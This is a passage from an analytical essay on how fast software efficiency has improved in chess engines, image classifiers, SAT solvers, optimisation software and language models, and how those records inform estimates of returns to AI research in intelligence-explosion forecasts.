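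These are reasonable grounds for using the law, but the adjustments are judgments, and each is about as large as the disagreement they are meant to resolve. A range of 0.5 to 2 leaves both outcomes open. A follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, builds a larger model on this work, but its authors "don't put much faith in the specific numbers".

### Estimates from 2026

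According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), existing estimates of r for AI research use training efficiency, and nobody knows whether the returns for runtime efficiency are similar. A proper estimate would include both. The same work warns that the estimates come from years in which computing grew very fast. If that growth made some of the software gains possible, crediting all of them to research makes r look too high.

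In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects to measuring research input with a single number, because this implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli divides progress into efficiency, which determines how much work a computer can do on tasks that AI already handles, and capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Returns to both must be above 1 for progress to keep accelerating. With efficiency gains alone, people would still have to do the remaining tasks, which would hold up research. With capability gains alone, the same computing would be spread over more tasks.

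The estimates are 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22). In simulations that varied all the uncertain inputs, progress kept accelerating in 49% of cases. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of them.

The rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs together. Progress accelerated in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten. Tadepalli's model covers the computing used to run AI systems, but one of the estimates it uses, Erdil and Besiroglu's for computer vision, is about training.

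Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate how much more productive AI research becomes when AI systems improve. They measure improvement on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%. They put the actual figure at about 9% since coding agents appeared, based on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, and think it has been rising.

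Cunningham and colleagues call this a back-of-the-envelope figure. They say the biggest unknowns that AI companies could help resolve include how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside the companies and how research spending is divided among people, data, experiments and running AI systems.

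## How well do chess and image classification predict gains in large AI models?

Christiano offered his prize for testing old chess engines because he wanted to forecast AI. He expects AI systems to eventually do AI research, which would multiply the effort going into software, and he wanted to know how much improvement that effort would produce. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* he acknowledges that chess isn't the most relevant field, but says it has an unusually long history and an unusually clear measure of performance.

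The effort that went into chess engines is poorly recorded, although their results are well documented. Grace points out that even when one person writes an engine, outsiders can't tell how much time the author spent or how many of the ideas came from other programmers. Christiano offered a separate, smaller prize for a plausible estimate of the total investment in chess engines. Fishtest's daily counts provide a record of effort for Stockfish but not for earlier engines.

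### Runtime gains as extra workers

Tom Davidson, who builds takeoff models, needs the records for a different purpose. In his 2023 compute-centric model, and in the papers he and his colleagues wrote for Forethought in 2025, a gain in runtime efficiency lets the same machines run more copies of an AI system. The 2023 model also covers hardware research, spending on computers, and the period when AI does only part of the research. The main 2025 model holds computing power fixed and starts when AI does all the research.

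The assumed rate of efficiency gains greatly affects how many copies of an AI system the same computers are projected to run. Forethought estimates that the computers needed to train a leading AI system of early 2025 could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each producing about ten words a second. If the number is 300,000 and runtime efficiency doubles every 15 months, as it did for classifiers at AlexNet's level, the same computers can run 1.2 million copies after two and a half years. If efficiency doubles every six months, the rate Forethought assumes for language models, they can run 9.6 million.

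*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* defines a doubling of software as the point when the same computers can run twice as many copies of an AI. It also counts improvements that make the AI smarter or faster, which it converts into the number of extra copies that would speed up research by the same amount.

The model uses the ImageNet record to estimate r, the returns to research effort. The calculation starts from Epoch AI's 1.4 for computer vision, which rests on a nine-month doubling time for training efficiency, and several adjustments bring it to about 3. The next step removes the easy improvements that came with ever bigger machines, since the model's stock of computers is fixed. Davidson and his colleagues reason that Hernandez and Brown's method leaves those improvements out because it holds accuracy at AlexNet's level. That method gives 16 months instead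 of nine, so they multiply:

3 × 9 / 16 = 1.7

A last adjustment, for returns that get worse over time, lowers the median to 1.2. Without the ImageNet step, it would be about 2.1.

The correction for scale is doubtful, though the worry behind it is reasonable. Erdil and Besiroglu, whose study gave the nine-month figure, found similarly fast progress at an accuracy close to AlexNet's, so most of the gap between nine and 16 months probably comes from how the two teams counted training compute.

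The model also assumes that software has recently doubled every three months, and that automating AI research makes progress 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8. At the median, the first doubling takes 11 days. With the ImageNet runtime doubling time of 15 months instead, it would take eight weeks. But the three-month figure includes gains in capability, which the authors converted into copies, so the two rates measure different things.

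### The case for using old records

Software in unrelated fields has improved at similar rates. Stockfish's efficiency doubled every 19 months between 2013 and 2021, and the computing that ImageNet classifiers needed halved every 13 to 15 months. Business planning programs, which use neither chess search nor neural networks, doubled in speed every 13 months for two decades. Hernandez and Brown think something like Moore's law may apply to algorithms for the optimisation problems people care most about. Programmers in these fields shared few techniques, so a common rate would be evidence of something general about how people improve software.

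Chess has kept the same measure of performance for decades, whereas image classification moved to harder tests as networks improved. Christiano thinks this is the main difference between the two as evidence. Old chess engines still run, so a tester can repeat the comparison with better controls.

Christiano also defended learning from imperfect comparisons. He would bet on a forecaster who collects facts about many fields over one who dismisses every field that differs from future AI. In some problems, such as multiplying numbers, nearly all the gains of recent decades came from hardware. He expects AI that helps with research to behave more like chess, logic solving, factoring and image classification than like multiplication.

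### Did people pick these fields because they improved steadily?

A commenter on Christiano's proposal argued that the long history and smooth record he liked were signs of a biased choice. A field with an unusually long history has probably made unusually slow progress, and a smooth record means nobody made one huge breakthrough. In other problems, the commenter wrote, a single paper cut the computing needed by 20 orders of magnitude. A forecaster who picks chess has therefore already assumed slow, steady progress.

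Christiano replied that he would be happy to study fields with breakthroughs but knew of very few breakthroughs on problems people cared about. He said people had usually found the breakthrough before the problem mattered. He granted that work on board games began early because they offer an obvious, simple method to start from.

Grace worried about the opposite bias. People write about the problems where progress is fast, some authors want to show that their field deserves money, and researchers put more effort into whatever a benchmark measures. She advised treating many such estimates as "optimistic rather than representative". She trusted competitions more than retrospective surveys, and problems that researchers chose early more than ones they chose after seeing the results.

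Grace's data on SAT solvers show how large this bias can be. The organisers of the 2007, 2009 and 2011 competitions reused some industrial and handmade problems. The best time on the 189 problems she could compare fell by an average of 19% a year, or a halving every 3.3 years. The SAT researcher João Marques-Silva had compiled a different set to illustrate the field's fast progress. One of his problems took 40.66 seconds to solve in 1994 and 0.02 seconds in 2001, a halving every eight months.

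Marques-Silva's figures cover earlier years, and Grace couldn't tell what hardware produced them, so faster computers may explain part of the difference. But his tables include one problem, c6288, that no solver finished within the time limit, even in 2008. A forecaster could have gotten almost any rate of progress from this field, depending on which problem they chose.

Sherry and Thompson's survey of algorithm families is the broadest check, and Forethought uses it as an outside view. For problems with very large datasets, close to half of the families had barely improved in several decades. About a quarter doubled in efficiency every one to three years, and another quarter doubled more than once a year. The median family improved by 28% a year, or one doubling every 2.8 years.

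Classifiers and recent versions of Stockfish improved faster than the median family but much more slowly than the fastest quarter. That seems a fair range to compare with AI, because many of the families that barely improved had few people still working on them or little room left to improve, and neither is true of AI.

### Other software on the same machines

The record of efficiency gains in mixed-integer programming is about as clean as those in chess and image classification. Mixed-integer programming is linear programming in which some quantities, such as the number of trucks to send, must be whole numbers. Companies pay for software that solves these problems, so old releases survive. Robert Bixby ran successive versions of two commercial programs, CPLEX and Gurobi, on 1,892 real problems with the hardware held fixed. Hernandez and Brown plotted his results by release date and found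 that speed doubled every 13 months for 21 years. At that rate the programs became several hundred thousand times faster, while computers became about 1,500 times faster under Moore's law.

Bixby was Gurobi's chief executive and had a reason to show large gains. But when a program failed to solve a problem in 30,000 seconds, he recorded its time as 30,000, which made the older versions look faster and the gains smaller. Grace describes an earlier form of the test, for which Bixby removed many problems that he considered too easy. This probably raised the measured speed-up, since harder problems improved faster in the SAT competitions. Problems there that had first taken over 100 seconds improved by 24% a year, and those that had taken less than a second improved by 9%.

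Hernandez and Brown know of no related field with more measured progress over those years, so Bixby's result is closer to the upper end than to a typical case. Linear programming without the whole-number condition improved much less. On one type of problem, software became 3,300 times faster in the years before 2004, twice the hardware gain, and then hardly improved until 2011. Erdil and colleagues estimate the field's doubling time at 6.3 years.

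Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran a test much like the one Christiano wanted for chess. They put old solvers on a 2019 server and new solvers on a 1999 PC with a 467 MHz Pentium III. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The table shows how many problems each one solved.

| Solver | Solved on the 1999 PC | Solved on the 2019 server |
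|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSAT (2019) | 77 | 195 |

The new solvers on the old PC solved 94 problems on average and the old solvers on the new server solved 80, which Fichte and colleagues call a slight advantage for software.

Old solvers on the old PC solved 53 problems on average. New software alone added 41 and new hardware alone added 27, but together they added 138, about twice the sum of the two. Twenty years of hardware progress let Grasp solve only three more problems, but let MapleSAT solve 118 more. The modern solvers suit modern machines, which is the adaptation that Christiano wanted to separate out in chess. Any split of the joint gain between hardware and software is therefore arbitrary.

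The number of problems solved doesn't measure how much computing a solver saved. Fichte and colleagues stress that the choice of problems also matters. They left out the newest and largest problems because the old PC couldn't run them. Researchers had often used the chosen set to tune solvers, which favours the new solvers. Limiting the tests to one processor core takes away part of the new server's advantage. One strong old solver, BerkMin, no longer ran on any current system.

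Grace's other fields are harder to turn into rates. Go programs improved for three decades by about one stone a year, where a stone is a handicap of one extra piece on the board. Doubling the computing added around 100 Elo points, with shrinking returns, so she credits hardware with about half the progress. The largest number factored grew by 5.5 digits a year and reached 222 digits. But the processor time used to set a record had risen about ten-thousand-fold since 1990, and she couldn't say how much of the growth came from better algorithms.

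Software and hardware contributed about equally to her physics simulations, but the figures come from a report that argued for supporting such simulations. In the report's most striking example, better algorithms made a method for simulating magnetic materials ten million times faster between 1970 and 1995.

The table shows the rates beside the people who chose the problems.

| Software | Period | Doubling time | Who chose the problems |
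|---|---|---|---|
| Marques-Silva's SAT problem | 1994–2001 | 8 months | A researcher illustrating fast progress |
| Mixed-integer programming | 21 years | 13 months | The chief executive of a vendor |
| Magnetic materials | 1970–1995 | 13 months | Authors seeking support for simulation |
| Median algorithm family | Several decades | 2.8 years | Authors of a broad survey |
| SAT competitions | 2007–2011 | 3.3 years | Contest organisers |

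All the estimates under two years come from people who had a reason to show progress, so some of the agreement between fields comes from selection. The ImageNet figures are less affected because the contest's makers chose the pictures before anyone knew how well networks would do, but Hernandez and Brown still chose a field that people generally agreed had improved.

Machine learning, the last field Grace surveyed, shows that extrapolating from accuracy alone would have missed later progress. In 2013 she found "steeply diminishing" progress in percentage accuracy. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, had written the year before that language and vision software tended to level off well below human ability. Her survey quotes an email from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, who attributed AlexNet's victory a few months earlier to an old method, a few tricks and a very efficient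 program for graphics chips.

### Chess tricks and general methods

The same commenter thought that chess progress was too specific to the game to tell us much about large AI models. For most of the field's history, programmers had improved engines with techniques that don't help language models, such as compact ways to store a position, better scoring rules, and tables of openings and endgames.

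Christiano answered that machine learning is also "a slow accumulation of little tricks". His reply has force because a forecaster needs only the rate at which people found tricks, not the tricks themselves. But that rate depends on how many people are looking. Individuals, pairs and university groups wrote most Go programs. Private investment in AI startups rose from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018, by a count that Hernandez and Brown cite. With so many people in the field, they might find tricks much faster, or use up the easy ones sooner.

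This objection applies less to ImageNet. Hernandez and Brown thought most of the methods behind its gains, such as shortcut connections and normalisation, were fairly independent of the task. They expected similar rates of improvement on other tasks that attract heavy investment and where people agree that progress has been large. Language models meet both conditions. Hernandez and Brown were less sure about tasks that don't, including some kinds of reasoning, where the same methods might bring only small gains.

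Neural networks might also improve differently from search programs, but evidence from chess suggests that the difference isn't large at runtime. Leela's rating rises with computing power much as a traditional engine's does, and Stockfish's efficiency kept doubling about every 15 months after it adopted a network. However, part of Stockfish's gain came from extra training, and the older records of search programs include nothing comparable.

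### What it takes to reach a new level

Gains at a fixed level of performance leave out the computing saved by the first system to reach that level, which Hernandez and Brown think is the larger part. They reason that brute force, trying every possibility, would need an astronomical amount of computing for any interesting task, so the ideas that first made the task feasible saved more than any gain measured since. They suggest that new capabilities "might represent 100x or more" in efficiency. If researchers had made an extra hundredfold gain of this kind during the seven years in which training efficiency rose 44-fold, the total gain would be 4,400-fold, and efficiency would have doubled about every seven months instead of every 16.

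The hundredfold figure is a judgment based on thought experiments. To replace it with evidence, Hernandez and Brown propose measuring how an old method's performance rises with training compute, fitting a curve, and estimating how much compute the method would need to reach the new level. This works only if the curve holds far beyond the data, and in chess an old engine may never reach the modern level.

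Forethought agrees that new capabilities matter more than cheaper old ones. AI became economically important mainly by doing new things, and developers were generally more excited by GPT-4 than by GPT-3.5 Turbo, which mostly made an existing model cheaper. Davidson and his colleagues judge that using a doubling of training efficiency to train a better model is worth about as much as two doublings in the number of AI copies. They base this on estimates of 1.7 doublings from small machine-learning experiments and 2.5 from studies of human productivity.

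The objection has less force when the question is how many copies of an existing AI system a given set of computers can run, because a forecaster then wants the efficiency gain at a fixed, old level of performance. In chess, the closest equivalent is the Fritz comparison, in which efficiency doubled every three and a half years. But nobody was still trying to make 1995-level play more efficient, whereas companies have a strong incentive to make a useful AI cheaper to run.

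### Language models

Training efficiency improved faster for language models than the ImageNet record would have suggested. Epoch AI estimates that between 2012 and 2023 the computing needed to train a language model to a fixed level halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. Hernandez and Brown's ImageNet estimate of 16 months lies outside that interval. Over 11 years, efficiency that doubles every 16 months rises about 300-fold, while efficiency that doubles every eight months rises more than 90,000-fold.

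The largest gain at a single level of language performance is for GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Davidson and his colleagues report that Epoch AI found the computing needed to match GPT-2 fell about a hundredfold in three years, halving every 5.4 months. They add that Epoch AI did not find a much larger gain over any period.

Epoch AI's estimate also covers the ImageNet years, so the difference does not necessarily mean that progress sped up afterward. Some of the difference comes from the method, because Erdil and Besiroglu's fit to published image classifiers gives a doubling time of about nine months, almost the same as for language. The rest may come from the task. Hernandez and Brown also measured machine translation, where the Transformer, the design that most language models now use, matched a 2014 network with 61 times less training compute. They estimated that this took three years,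 a doubling time of six months.

In 2020, the translation record was the closest available to one for language models, and it was a better guide than ImageNet. Hernandez and Brown said at the time that their ImageNet figure probably understated progress on the most important AI systems, partly because translation had improved faster. But the translation record was weak evidence because it covered only one pair of networks over three years, and a cautious forecaster could reasonably have preferred the longer ImageNet record.

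Language models have also gained from changes made after the main training run, such as further training on examples of a task, better prompts, and programs that let a model use tools, and the ImageNet record has no counterpart to these gains. Forethought cites an analysis in which a single change of this kind often improved performance on particular tasks as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would, and occasionally as much as an increase of about a hundredfold.

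The comparison is much weaker for runtime efficiency, because Forethought's figures for language models don't come from counting operations. Forethought expects runtime efficiency to have improved at roughly the same rate as training efficiency. In a later paper, Davidson and his colleagues reason more cautiously that a fourfold gain in training efficiency brings a two- to fourfold gain in runtime efficiency.

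The lower figure follows from a rule known as Chinchilla scaling, under which developers should train a model on about 20 tokens (short pieces of text) for each parameter. The computing for training grows with the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so

training compute ∝ parameters × 20 × parameters ∝ parameters²

A model trained with a quarter of the compute then has half the parameters and takes about half the compute to run. The gain at runtime is closer to fourfold if the new method also reduces the compute needed per parameter. At eight months per doubling, training efficiency rises fourfold in 16 months, so runtime efficiency should double every 8 to 16 months. The ImageNet doubling times of 13 and 15 months are at the slow end of this range, as is Stockfish's 15 months since 2021.

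Developers can also reduce the computation needed to run a finished language model by training a small model to imitate a large one, removing parameters, storing numbers at lower precision, reusing earlier results, or sending easy questions to a smaller model. Davidson and his colleagues account for these methods by raising their runtime estimate of r from about 1 to between 1 and 2.

Prices have fallen faster than any of these rates. An informal analysis that Forethought cites found that the number of tokens a dollar buys, from models of equal performance, had doubled about every 3.6 months since November 2021, or about tenfold a year. But prices also fall when chips improve, sellers accept smaller margins, or competition forces prices down. For example, a company can halve its price without any technical progress by cutting it from four times its costs to twice its costs.

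In a rough calculation, a doubling every 3.6 months gives ten doublings over three years. Hardware improving at the pace of Moore's law accounts for one and a half of them, and the cut in margins just described accounts for one more. The remaining seven and a half would mean a doubling every 4.8 months. Forethought likewise thinks software explains the great majority of the decline.

Even so, the remainder isn't comparable with the ImageNet doubling times of 13 and 15 months, because it includes lower precision and better use of each chip, which ImageNet operation counts leave out. It also includes gains from extra training of small models, which the developer pays for. Runtime efficiency therefore probably improved faster for language models than for ImageNet classifiers, but the size of the difference can't be determined from prices. Forethought settles on a doubling time of about six months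 for both training and runtime, halfway between the eight months for training and the roughly four months from prices.
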